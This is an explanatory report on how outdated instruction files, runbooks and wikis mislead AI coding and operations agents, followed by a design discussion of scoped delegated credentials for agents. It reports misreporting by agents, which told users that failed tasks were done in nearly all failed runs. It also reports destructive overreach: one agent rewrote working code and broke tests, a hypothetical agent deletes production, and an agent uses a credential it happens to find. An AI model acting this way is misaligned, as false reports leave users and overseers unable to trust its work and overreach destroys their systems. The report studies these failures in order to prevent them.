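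The difference was in how many tool calls the models made, where a tool call is a single action such as running a command or opening a file. On the pyflow tasks, Sonnet typically used 7.8 calls with the stale line and 5.8 with the corrected one, an increase of about a third. This result is tentative because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Haiku used fewer calls with the stale line, but its runs varied so much that this is weak evidence. In aghub, the stale line added about two calls for each model when the bug report was vague and almost none when it named the function.

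Programmers call this kind of problem technical debt. The principal is the work of fixing the fault, and the interest is the extra work people do until it is fixed. Here the principal is a one-line correction and the interest is about two tool calls per session. If 50 sessions a week run that test command, the agents waste about 100 calls a week, or 5,000 a year. The experiment measured how many extra calls agents make when they encounter the outdated line, but not how often they encounter it in ordinary work, so the 50 sessions are only an illustration. The experiment does suggest checking the test command first, since most tasks need it.

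A company may reasonably ignore 100 short commands, but it should care more about fixes that an agent treats as tested. Both problems continue because the agents worked around the outdated line and left it in place. They reached the right folder or ran real tests in 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, usually within two calls. Their final reply mentioned the mismatch in only 21 of these runs. None of the replies proposed correcting the line, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs.

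This is partly to the agents' credit, because the bug report asked for a bug fix and rewriting documentation goes beyond that task. Haiku often gave this reason when it pointed out other outdated parts of aghub's file without changing them. But an agent needs no extra permission to tell the user that a line is wrong. Sonnet reported the old test folder in 17 of 20 runs in which the bug report named the function. In those runs, it usually came across the outdated command while checking its fix. When it came across the command earlier, while reproducing the bug, it never mentioned it at the end.

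### How many instruction files are stale?

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, looked for stale references in the instruction files of 356 public repositories. They used an existing checker built for ordinary documentation. It extracts the names of functions, files and other code elements from the current instruction file, then searches for each name in the current code and in the code from when developers first added the instruction file. It counts a reference as stale if the name appears only in the older version.

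It flagged 230 of 18,048 references (1.27%), in 82 repositories (23.0% of the sample). One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged references and found that 32 were stale, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. Many false alarms were ordinary English words that had once appeared somewhere in the code. At least half of the affected repositories had only one flagged reference, so a single false alarm could cause a repository to be counted as affected.

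The checker also misses stale references if developers added both the reference and the code after the first version of the file. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23.0% as a sign that the method works, not as a precise estimate of how common the problem is. The checker can show that a name has vanished from the code, but not whether a written convention still holds or whether an agent would act on the reference.

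In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) report more reassuring results for file and folder paths. They checked 41,090 mentions of paths in more than 3,000 projects and estimate that 2.2% were wrong. They also followed paths that were correct when developers wrote them, for a median of 1.7 months. Only 2.6% went stale in that time, and developers corrected or removed 61% of those, mostly in the same change that moved the code. The rest tended to stay uncorrected. At the end of the study, 6.8% of projects contained at least one stale path, and half of these paths had been wrong for 59 days or more.

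A file's age is a poor guide to whether it is out of date. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found 24 files that nobody had changed since creating them, although work on all 24 projects had continued. Some of those files may still be correct. In a sample of 367 instruction files, *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) found that files left unedited through more code changes did not have more references that matched nothing.

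### When the file and the code disagree

A team may also change how it writes code and forget to update the rule in its instruction file. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects with this problem. In one, the existing code records messages with Python's logging system, while the instruction file prescribes the simpler "print". The agent had to add a feature that required four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's. The experiment covered 16 kinds of convention and, for each, swapped which option appeared in the file and which in the code, so a model's own preferences could not explain the overall result.

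The agents followed the instruction file in 649 of 720 choices, or 90.1%, and the existing code in 4.2%. The rest matched neither. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of 80 runs, but in those runs it still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices. In one reply, the agent described the existing modules as going against CLAUDE.md, so it had taken the working code to be wrong.

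Codex mentioned the conflict between the stale file and the existing code in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote the code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

They attribute the agents' behaviour to how the instruction file and the code reach the model. The coding tool passes on the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a tool that opens files. AI companies train models to rank instructions above tool output as a defence against prompt injection. The same training would give an outdated rule priority over the code that contradicts it.

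Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and report the inconsistency if documentation and code disagree. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting working modules. This fits their explanation but doesn't test it strictly, because a clear order about this conflict might work whatever the cause. A stricter test would be to deliver the same outdated rules as tool output and check whether agents still follow them.

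Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour earlier, in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, but do not settle what causes it. In 39 trials with a written standard that contradicted the code, agents followed the standard on every contested decision, even when it prescribed the worse practice. For example, they divided money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, although the code used whole cents.

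A second experiment gave agents a correct standard, no standard or a standard that prescribed the worse practice. Agents wrote the better form in 100% of scored decisions with the correct standard, 33% with no standard and 0% with the bad one. Each figure covers more than 1,000 decisions but only ten trials, and an agent that follows a document once will probably follow it again in the same trial. The bad standard was wrong from the beginning, so it only approximates an outdated one, although an agent can't see a document's history unless somebody shows it.

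### Why a wrong path is easier to notice

An agent that uses a wrong path usually gets an error. Even the empty test run in pyflow printed a message. The agent can then search for the folder, and finding the tests shows that the file was wrong.

Following an outdated convention produces no such error, because code that calls "print" or divides floating-point numbers still runs. In Xu and Wu's experiment, every Claude Code run passed the tests, although most of its choices contradicted the rest of the code. A reviewer might notice the difference later, or might assume that the team had adopted a new style.

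An agent that notices a disagreement between the instructions and the code still has to work out which is out of date. Ghimire and Damian also examined 184 written rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. They confirmed that the code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day developers wrote them. Some were rules for a change still under way. One project's file forbids a library of screen components because the team is removing it, but the code still imported that library in 132 places when the team wrote the rule. An agent that followed the existing code instead of the rule would add more uses of the library.

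The sentence that Xu and Wu propose could therefore do harm in such a project. They tested it only where the file was the outdated source. The second half of the sentence helps because it requires the agent to report each conflict, and both agents did so in all 160 runs that included the sentence. A person who knows about the planned change can then correct the agent before accepting its work.

### Correcting the line or deleting it

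Correcting the instruction worked best in both experiments that compared it with deletion. For file paths, the correction stopped every use of the old location. After deletion, agents in 20 aghub runs still guessed the old folder from the structure of the code. Deleting the test command in pyflow saved Sonnet no effort, because it had to work out how to run the tests and again used 7.8 calls.

Deletion helped more with conventions. Mohammadi and colleagues found that removing the bad standard raised the share of better choices from 0% to 33%. The agents still chose the worse form two times out of three even though they could see better code, so they evidently don't pick up a convention reliably just by reading examples.

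If an engineer discovers that a rule is out of date but can't find out what replaced it, she can't correct it. Deleting it is still better than leaving it for the agent's next session.

### Mistakes that agents do not recover from

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* tested two models from one company on small bugs planted in code. When an agent went wrong, it usually just had to search again. Documents can also mislead agents into mistakes that are harder to undo, though the evidence is more limited or comes from somewhat different situations.

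*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes building a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation with Claude Code. Vasilopoulos, a chemist by background, had the agent write all the code, guided by 34 documents about the system's parts. He says outdated documents were the main way this setup failed. At least twice, the agent followed them and wrote code that conflicted with recent changes. One document described combat using character statistics he had since replaced, so the agent connected the damage calculations to the old system. The code looked correct, and the mistake appeared only in testing.

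The developer spent one to two hours a week keeping the documents current, with help from a program that warns the agent when code has changed but its document hasn't. This is one developer's account of one project, and he could count only the failures he noticed. Mistakes of this kind often look like correct work, so he may have missed some.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on calendars, task lists and email, where a mistake can produce no error. The agents relied on their own earlier success with a tool rather than on an outdated document. In one example, an agent had scheduled a meeting by entering the participants in a field called "attendees", which the service later renamed "guests". When the agent used the old name again, the service accepted the request but ignored the unknown field. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the meeting, but the stored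 event had no participants.

When the documentation didn't fully explain what the values meant, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 23% of tasks, compared with 63% for agents with no experience. Complete documentation was of limited help to the experienced agents because they seldom looked at it. They reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs. Announcing the update barely helped. Checking the stored result afterwards was more effective, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

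In the retailer's case, the error is obvious, but a mistake would be hard to undo. If the agent responds to the error on "orders-test" as the agents in pyflow and aghub did to theirs, it will look for the environment the runbook must refer to and carry on. This worked well in pyflow and aghub because looking in the wrong folder did no damage, but if the retailer's agent tries the wrong environment first, it deletes production.

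## How does an outdated procedure cause a failure in operations?

An operations agent usually has to search for its instructions, unlike a coding agent, which receives its instruction file at the start of every session. A company may have thousands of runbook and wiki pages, too many to show a language model at once, so the agent's actions depend on which pages the search returns.

### From an alarm to a runbook page

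Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way to give a model relevant documentation. A program splits the pages into passages and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the passage is about. When an alarm arrives, the program creates an embedding of the alarm's text, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then advises an engineer or starts to act.

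*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes such an agent at AWS. Its instructions require it to consult the runbook before using any other tool. It receives the five best passages, checks logs if needed, and posts a diagnosis with recommended actions on the ticket, typically within 36 seconds.

An outdated page can be chosen over the current one at every stage of this process, starting with the search. Similarity scores measure what a passage is about, not whether it is still true. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the policy is almost equally similar to both versions. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) found that contradictions of a statement were on average slightly more similar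 to it (0.81) than rewordings were (0.80). Changing a port number from 8000 to 8080 alters less of a sentence than rephrasing it does, so a program that uses similarity to clean up a wiki can't tell a correction from a repetition.

The search can also miss the current page. The AWS team's system favours variety among the five passages, so if two versions of a page are nearly identical, it may drop the current one. A search for a fault is also unlikely to find a page that announces a change without mentioning any fault.

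If the prompt then contains both versions and they differ only in the value, the model has no good reason to prefer either. When Yadav required a model to answer questions about facts that had changed, it gave the old value in 15% to 40% of cases, depending on the kind of fact. It did best on software versions, where the higher number is usually the newer one. The tests and the model were small, and Yadav's company develops the memory system he proposes as the remedy.

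If the prompt contains only the old version of a document, the model may abandon an answer it would otherwise have got right. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often this happened across 317 cases in which official guidance, law, software or platform policy had changed. When the prompt simply included the outdated document, 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's became wrong. When the prompt told the model to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Newer models are also vulnerable. One outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5.

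Models were least likely to change their answers on software questions, where the document overturned 17% to 35% of answers even when the prompt told the model to follow it. This is only mildly reassuring for a company's runbooks, because the models could have learned about public software during training but would not have learned what a retailer calls its staging environment. A model with no answer of its own to compare with the runbook has even less basis for rejecting it.

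In the last stage, the AWS agent gives advice based on the outdated runbook. It has to link to the runbook as its source, and an engineer who follows the link will find the instruction there, so the advice looks well founded. But the link only shows that the agent quoted the runbook correctly, and the advice is still wrong because the runbook is outdated.

### What experienced staff leave out

Even an up-to-date runbook leaves out things its writers assumed everyone knew. Experienced staff know the exceptions, such as never restarting a service while the monthly accounts are running, and they know when to phone the database team instead of trying again. When the runbook is out of date, they also know which steps to skip, such as one that refers to a machine the company no longer has.

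*Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a real case from an Amazon service that analyses A/B tests, which compare two versions of something on different groups of users. A user asked why a long-running analysis had disappeared. An agent working from the documentation gave a coherent answer that agreed with it but was wrong. The agent suggested that an automated process had replaced the analysis or that the default view was hiding it. The engineer who handled the ticket knew that a scheduled update had restarted the computer, and that the restarted analysis was then subject to a time limit that the documentation didn't mention.

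Masoero used language models to compare 192 pairs of answers, one from the agent and one from human staff. In 83.9% of the pairs, the person made an important correct point that the agent had missed, typically about permissions, whom to contact or a system's temporary state. The agent added something the person had left out in 91.1% of the pairs, so the documentation was still useful.

The order of steps can matter too. *Incident Memory* (2026) notes that an investigation can take a different course depending on whether the engineer first checks the systems a service relies on or looks for changes in the structure of its data. A numbered list seldom shows whether the steps must be done in that order or the author just happened to write them that way.

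A missing step in a runbook is harder to notice than a wrong one, which often produces an error, as outdated paths did for the coding agents. The agent can complete every step on the page without an error and still omit the check that would have made an experienced engineer stop.

An outdated step that grants unnecessary access is even harder to notice. Suppose the first step in the retailer's runbook is to switch to an administrator role, because an old rebuilding tool required it. The new tool works with much narrower permissions, but the switch still succeeds. The agent then does the rest of the repair as an administrator, and nothing in the result shows that the switch was unnecessary.

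### The outdated wiki at Amazon

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had several outages within a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four severe incidents. In one, on 5 March, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices or account information for six hours. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), more than 22,000 users reported problems during the outage early that month, and Amazon attributed it to "a software code deployment".

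Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company described the outages as unrelated and said they were limited to its retail systems. That distinguishes them from the December outage at AWS, where Jacobs reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes.

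Amazon didn't say which incident the wiki contributed to, what was on the page or what the engineer did. Roytburg's headline attributes the website crash to the old wiki, but the statement doesn't support linking the wiki to the six-hour outage. The wiki incident and the outage could be the same event, since an engineer might deploy ordinary code on bad advice, but they could equally be separate.

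Amazon and the press also disagree about how much AI contributed. The Financial Times saw an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, and a later version without that line. The newspaper also reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies both that AI-written code was involved in any of the incidents and that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. That would be compatible with Amazon's denial if the friction applied to all changes to those parts, whether or not anyone had used AI.

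The company blames a user's error and calls the cause "unrelated to AI", as it did after the Kiro outage. It adds that its systems allowed the error to have a broader impact than it should have. An engineer who read the wiki without AI might have done the same thing, but might also have seen on the page when somebody last edited it, or a colleague's comment that it was out of date. The AI tool's advice may not have included either.

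The word "inferred" also suggests that the wiki may not have contained the bad advice itself. The tool may have drawn a new conclusion from old facts, in which case someone checking each instruction on the page might have found nothing wrong. Amazon says it has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance, but gives no details.

### A harmless step and a renamed environment

The retailer's agent could make this kind of inference. When it searches for a way to repair staging, the old runbook ranks first because it describes this exact fault. The colleague who renamed the environments announced the change, but the search doesn't return the announcement because it is about a migration and doesn't mention faults.

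The agent tries to delete "orders-test", gets an error and searches again. This time it finds a planning page from the week of the migration, when "orders-a" was still an empty copy that the team practised on. The page describes "orders-a" as the new test environment, which was true for a few days, until the team moved the customers there.

The agent now has one page with an instruction to delete the test environment and another that identifies the test environment as "orders-a". Both were correct when written, and the agent can quote and link to both. The runbook's author had no reason to include a warning, because deleting a disposable copy was harmless, but the same step now deletes production.

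The deletion succeeds if the agent acts under the engineer's own role. If its credentials worked only in staging, the deletion would fail, and the engineer would see an error message that contradicts the wiki. But an agent that started with narrow access might still follow the outdated instruction to switch to an administrator role and gain the power to delete production.

### Learning from resolved tickets

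Two teams at Amazon have tried to repair documentation by comparing an agent's answer with what a person did to resolve the same ticket. If the person needed something the agent couldn't find, the documentation probably lacks it. This method captures some of the unwritten knowledge without asking experienced staff to recall it.

Masoero's system divides this work among several agents. One drafts an answer to each ticket using only the documentation. Another compares the draft with the employee's resolution and records any gap, and a third drafts a correction, which a person must approve. The system also tests itself with questions and checks for code changes that might make a page wrong. The agents have the same access as the on-call engineers they assist, so this remedy for outdated documents also relies on inherited access.

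Over 43 days, the system processed 499 tickets and found 92 gaps. It ran in shadow mode, so its answers didn't go directly to customers. To test the corrections, Masoero had the agent answer 35 tickets again after the documentation had changed. Judges who didn't know which answer was newer preferred the newer one in 71.4% of cases. This shows that the agent could use the added information. But each test repeated the ticket that had revealed the gap, so the results don't show whether answers to related questions also improved.

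More than 90% of the gaps were missing information, and few were outdated pages. Masoero warns that services whose configuration changes quickly may have more outdated pages. The system's check for outdated pages, which compares code changes with a list of related documents, found nothing during the trial. The list covered only 21 documents, so this doesn't show that the rest of the documentation was current. Masoero also didn't measure how long people spent checking the proposed corrections, so it's unclear whether the system saves work overall.

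D'Antonio and Xie worked with the real runbooks of a team of eight on-call engineers who ran a data reporting service. For the first eight weeks, the agent only commented on new tickets. For the next nine, a second agent also reviewed each resolved ticket, compared the resolution with the first agent's assessment and suggested edits to the runbook. The study covered 232 incidents, and the agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

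The suggestions do not appear to have made engineers update the runbook more often. According to the paper's weekly counts, engineers made 28 changes in the first phase and 21 in the second, although the number of tickets rose from 77 to 155. (The paper gives 28 as the total for the whole study, but its tables add up to 49.) Perhaps engineers had already filled the most obvious gaps, or they were too busy. D'Antonio and Xie observed that the busiest weeks had few updates per ticket and concluded that AI suggestions can't replace a policy that requires or rewards documentation work.

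D'Antonio and Xie also report that incidents took less time to resolve, but the evidence for this is weak. Alarm tickets closed faster towards the end of the first phase, but in the second the weekly average time to close them ranged from about one day to almost nine, with no steady improvement. The engineers liked the system and wanted to keep it, which counts in its favour, but D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge that their measurements don't prove that it produced more or better updates.

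During the study, the runbook grew from about 61,000 words to 82,000. The system could propose additions but had no way to identify obsolete material. This could make retrieval worse over time, because every added passage may go out of date and still match a search. Some participants suggested having the agent regularly compare the runbook with how the system currently behaves.

The agent's suggestions can also be wrong. It once proposed adding a check of a log file that didn't exist for that service, and a reviewer rejected the proposal. D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting an agent read its earlier feedback directly, because doing so can reinforce a bad solution.

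Either system might have failed to protect the retailer the first time its agent used the old runbook. Comparing answers with resolved tickets reveals an outdated name only after it has caused someone a problem, and here the first problem could be the loss of production.

### Owners, expiry dates, tests and live checks

The simplest way to find outdated pages earlier is to give each page an owner who must regularly confirm that it is correct. On the AWS team, updating the runbook was an expected part of on-call work, but nobody enforced it and active incidents came first. Naming an owner at least makes it clear who is responsible. But the owner may not hear about another team's changes, and the colleague who renamed the retailer's environments may not have known that the runbook existed. Searching the wiki for "orders-test" before completing the change would have helped, though it wouldn't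 find a page that only says "the test copy".

A company can also put an expiry date on each page. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether dates help by giving models the same document before and after it stopped applying. The models' answers changed little when the prompt gave only the dates. When the prompt stated when the document ceased to apply, the larger Qwen model changed its answer correctly in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. So an agent should be told plainly that a page has expired, not just given the date of its last edit. Ranking search results partly by date helped much less, reducing the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were reliable.

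The researchers in that experiment knew exactly when each document had stopped being valid, but the author of a runbook has to guess when it will. *Incident Memory* points out that operational facts age at different rates, so one validity period for the whole wiki won't suit both a phone number and a database design. A page due for review in six months could become wrong tomorrow. Another might expire while still correct, and if the agent refuses to use expired pages, it may lack the procedure it needs during an outage.

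Some systems replace an old fact as soon as a newer one arrives. Yadav's system stores each fact as a subject, a property and a value, so a new port number for a service replaces the old one. This almost eliminated outdated answers in his tests, which used simple statements with one changing value. But the announcement that the retailer's environments have new names is harder to match with a runbook step that says to delete "orders-test".

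Automatically testing the runbook's commands in a disposable copy of the system would be a better way to catch the renaming. A nightly test would have failed as soon as "orders-test" disappeared, provided the copy used the same names as the real system. If the test ran with narrow permissions, it could also show that the repair no longer needs the administrator role. But a test won't detect a missing warning, and it may pass a command that works on the wrong environment. Somebody also has to build and maintain the copy, which must be safe to destroy because the runbook's commands delete things.

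The agent can check the live system before it acts, whatever is in the documentation. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends taking a system's current status from tools such as logs and metrics, and warns that outdated instructions can be worse than none when they are used to make changes. If the retailer's agent had checked customer traffic, that evidence would probably have outweighed the two pages.

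This works only if someone chooses the right measurement. Traffic alone is not enough, because production may receive almost no orders at three in the morning, and a standby environment with no traffic may hold data that exists nowhere else.

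## How can an agent be given limited authority of its own?

Even if the retailer's agent checks the live system, it may choose the wrong environment, and the engineer's role would then let it delete production. If the agent instead had a credential that worked only on "orders-b" and expired within the hour, an attempt to delete "orders-a" would fail, whatever the agent had read or concluded.

Proposals for such credentials usually replace impersonation, where the system identifies only the engineer, with delegation, where it also identifies the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to issue tokens of either kind.

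Delegation adds the agent's identity, so a company can set rules for the agent and see afterwards what it did. It does not narrow access by itself. The limits depend on whoever chooses the token's permissions, destination and lifetime, and a company can also limit an impersonation token, for example to one environment and one hour.

### Exchanging one token for another

Token exchange takes place at an authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The retailer could use it as follows:

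1. The engineer logs in, and the server issues a token that identifies her, called the subject token. It can include a field named "may_act", which identifies the agent as a party that may act for her.
2. The agent proves its own identity and gets an actor token. One option that South discusses is SPIFFE, a standard under which a company's infrastructure gives each program a short-lived identity and renews it automatically.
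3. A program sends both tokens to the server and requests a new one. The request specifies where the agent will use the token (the audience) and which permissions it needs there (the scope).
4. The server validates both tokens, checks whether this agent may act for this engineer, and works out how much of the requested access the company's policy allows.
5. The server returns the new token, normally with its lifetime in seconds. If the permissions differ from those in the request, the response must list them.
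6. The agent sends the new token with each command. The service that controls the environment checks the token and can log both identities.

The main contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
  "sub": "engineer@retailer.example",
  "act": { "sub": "repair-agent@retailer.example" },
  "aud": "orders-b-control",
  "scope": "read restart rebuild",
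  "exp": 1796095800
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the server that issued the token. The "sub" field (for subject) identifies the engineer, and "act" (for actor) identifies the agent. The "aud" field (for audience) identifies the service that controls "orders-b", so the service for "orders-a" should reject the token. The "exp" field gives the expiry time, 3:30 a.m. UTC on 1 December 2026, as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. The server normally signs such a token, so the agent can't add a permission or extend the expiry without invalidating the signature.

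The standard leaves several decisions to the company. If the request contains no actor token, the result can only be impersonation. Even when it contains both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties.

An agent can also request too much authority when it asks for access to several services at once. Jones and colleagues explain that such a request covers every listed permission at every listed service. If the agent needs to read logs in production and rebuild staging, a single request for "read" and "rebuild" at both services would also cover reading logs in staging and rebuilding production. With two separate requests, the agent could ask for only the two rights it needs.

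The exchange also leaves the engineer's original token valid. If the agent can read that token, or the cloud login saved on her laptop, it can use either one instead of the narrow token. Another program should therefore request the exchange, and the agent should run somewhere it can't reach her credentials. If she starts it in her usual terminal and gives it a staging token, it can still use her credentials as well.

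### Effective authority

To decide what the agent may do for a particular task, the company can combine three sets of permissions:

effective authority = what the engineer may do ∩ what the agent may ever do ∩ what the task grant allows

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so a permission counts only if it is in all three sets. Suppose the retailer has four operations for each of its two environments, or eight permissions in total. "Rebuild" replaces an environment from its stored configuration, while "delete" removes it without a replacement.

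| Permission | Engineer | Agent's ceiling | Task grant | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders-a | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Restart orders-a | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rebuild orders-a | Yes | No | No | No |
| Delete orders-a | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read orders-b | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restart orders-b | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rebuild orders-b | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete orders-b | Yes | No | Yes | No |

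The engineer has eight permissions, the agent's ceiling contains five and the task grant contains four, but the agent can use only the three that are in all the sets. A permission included in one set by mistake can therefore be blocked by another. The engineer carelessly included deletion in the task grant, but the agent can't delete anything because its ceiling excludes deletion. The agent also can't restart production, because the task grant excludes that even though the ceiling allows it.

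The engineer's own permissions made no difference here because she has all eight. If a junior colleague who may only read and restart "orders-b" used the same agent with the same task grant, the agent would have only those two permissions. This prevents a shared agent from showing a new hire data he couldn't open himself.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose a similar rule. An agent can reach a resource only if a user with access has delegated authority to it, the delegation covers that resource, and the agent has an active session in the relevant part of the organisation. These conditions are checked each time the agent makes a request. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour so that it can read a folder. The agent loses access when the hour ends or when someone removes its session from the engineering department's area, even if Bob can still open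 the folder.

A token contains the permissions the server calculated when issuing it. If an engineer's manager removes her access to staging at 3:05, her agent's token may continue to work until it expires at 3:30 unless the service also checks her current permissions. Checking every request avoids this delay, but the system that answers the checks has to stay available, even during an outage the agent is trying to fix.

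### Delegating to another agent

An agent may pass part of a task to another agent, but each delegation can only keep the grant the same or narrow it. Suppose the repair agent, which has three permissions, asks a second agent to search the logs in "orders-b". The repair agent should pass on only the permission to read. The second agent's own ceiling might include reading logs in production, but it can't use that permission for this task because the repair agent never had it.

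South describes two ways to enforce this narrowing, which engineers call scope attenuation. In one, the repair agent asks the authorization server for a more limited token. This keeps control in one place and makes revocation simpler, but every delegation must wait for the server. The other uses tokens such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which the holder can restrict further without contacting the server. This suits agents that work with many others, but it makes revocation harder.

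A standard OAuth token can also list the earlier agents in a chain by placing one "act" field inside another. The list is useful to an investigator but doesn't restrict access, because Jones and colleagues require a service to base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor.

A company can also limit the length of the delegation chain. In Ibrahim and Li's scheme, a limit of zero stops an agent from delegating, and a limit of one allows one further step.

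Narrow permissions don't always enforce a limit on quantity. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record where one of them reserves the purchase before making it. The system must check the record and reserve the purchase in a single step, or both agents could find it unreserved and buy the item.

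Retries can break the same limit. If a purchase request times out, it may be unclear whether the purchase went through. Services often detect repeated requests by an identifier that stays the same across retries, but after a timeout an agent may change its plan and send a different request for the same purchase, which the service would not detect as a duplicate.

### Short-lived credentials

Short-lived tokens help most when someone copies or forgets a credential. If PocketOS's domain token had expired half an hour after Crane created it, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it in that file. They do much less against an agent that already has a valid token.

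South suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, since an agent can do a lot before even a short-lived credential expires. The retailer's grant could allow any number of log searches but only one rebuild. The agent could still waste that rebuild, but it couldn't keep rebuilding in a loop.

A company can also tie a token to a cryptographic key that the agent's software holds, so someone who copies the token from a log can't use it without the key. This doesn't help if an attacker misdirects the agent, because the agent then presents both the token and proof that it has the key.

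An agent's access token may expire before its task is finished. A refresh token lets a program get new access tokens, but Jones and colleagues say a server typically won't issue one when it exchanges one temporary credential for another. They allow exceptions for work that continues after the user has left. The company has to decide who can extend a grant overnight. Otherwise, engineers will ask for eight-hour tokens.

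### A broker that keeps the secret

A credential broker is a program that holds a secret and makes calls on the agent's behalf. For example, when the agent requests a rebuild of "orders-b", the broker checks that the grant allows this, adds the password or key, sends the command to the service and returns the result. The agent never receives the secret, so it can't paste the secret into a file or use it for something else.

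Zhou and Zhang survey several systems that give an agent limited authority. MiniScope passes on an agent's requests during a session without giving the agent a reusable credential. In SUDP, a custodian holds the credentials, checks the user's grant approving a specific operation, and carries out only that operation.

A broker can also offer narrower permissions than the service behind it. None of Railway's three ordinary token types covered only domains, but PocketOS could have given its token to a broker that accepted only requests to add or remove a domain. The agent would then have needed another credential to delete a volume.

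A credential broker limits an agent's authority only if it restricts which commands it passes on. If it adds the secret to any command the agent sends, the agent can't see the password but can still do everything the password allows. The broker also becomes a confused deputy, because it uses its own broad authority without checking whether the request should be allowed. Because it holds many secrets in one place, it also needs better protection than an engineer's laptop.

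### Revocation

An engineer who gives her agent a separate grant of access can revoke it if she notices the agent doing something odd, and still use her own login to repair the damage.

Revoking the grant at the authorization server prevents the agent from getting new tokens, but a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry will still accept the agent's existing token until it expires. To end access sooner, the server has to notify the services. South describes two ways to do this. The Shared Signals Framework lets systems report security events to one another almost immediately, and OpenID Provider Commands let a login service instruct an application to end a particular account's session.

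When the repair agent delegates work to the log-search agent, revoking the first agent's token doesn't automatically cancel the second's, because token exchange creates no lasting link between the two tokens. The company needs a record of which grant each token came from, and software that acts on that record. But it may not want to disable the log-search agent entirely, because that agent could also be searching logs for another engineer. VERA, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, revokes a single link between agents, and a shared agent keeps its access as long as another valid authorization route remains.

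Some of the agent's commands may already be waiting to run. Shajari describes a trading agent whose order passes its check and enters a queue. Before another program submits the order, market conditions change and the agent's trading limit falls. If the system numbers each version of the agent's authority, it can check the number again just before submission and reject an order approved under the old version. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker in one trading setting. The retailer could apply the same check to a queued rebuild command.

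A command that has already reached the service is harder to stop. Zhou and Zhang point out that cancelling it requires the service's cooperation, and that revocation can't recall data someone has already received. If the rebuild request timed out just before 3:10, revoking the grant blocks a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first one worked. The engineer has to query the service or check the environment to find out.

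In October 2025, South called revocation across chains of agents "largely unsolved". Zhou and Zhang still listed it as an open challenge in November 2026. A company that can't be sure of cutting off access quickly should therefore rely more on credentials that expire soon and have low usage limits.

### Three ways to identify an agent

Treating an agent as an extension of its user works best for personal, low-risk tasks, such as searching the user's documents. It requires no new accounts, and the agent can't access anything the user can't. But it works poorly for an engineer with production access, unless she can run the agent under a second, limited account.

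An agent with its own identity suits work that no specific person has requested, such as a nightly check of backups or the read-only alarm investigations run by the team behind Kiro. South expects the most common form in companies to be an enhanced service account, whose token also records which model and version the agent uses. An administrator can limit or close this account without affecting any employee. But if several people share the agent, it still accumulates permissions, and the service can't identify who is making a request.

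A grant that names both the user and the agent best fits a task that a particular person requests, such as repairing staging. It lets the company calculate the intersection for each person and record who was involved. It also takes the most work, because someone has to register the agent, define the task's permissions and set up the services to interpret the token. South adds that no popular protocol supports an agent that works for a whole team at once, such as in a group chat whose members have different permissions.

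The designs compare as follows for the failures that earlier incidents and examples involved:

| Failure | Extension of the user | Agent's own identity | Grant that names both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive act outside the task | Possible wherever the user has permission | Possible wherever the agent has permission | Possible only within the grant |
| Use of a credential the agent finds | Possible | Possible | Possible |
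| Hidden instructions from an outsider | Can exploit all the user's access | Can exploit all the agent's access | Can exploit only the grant |
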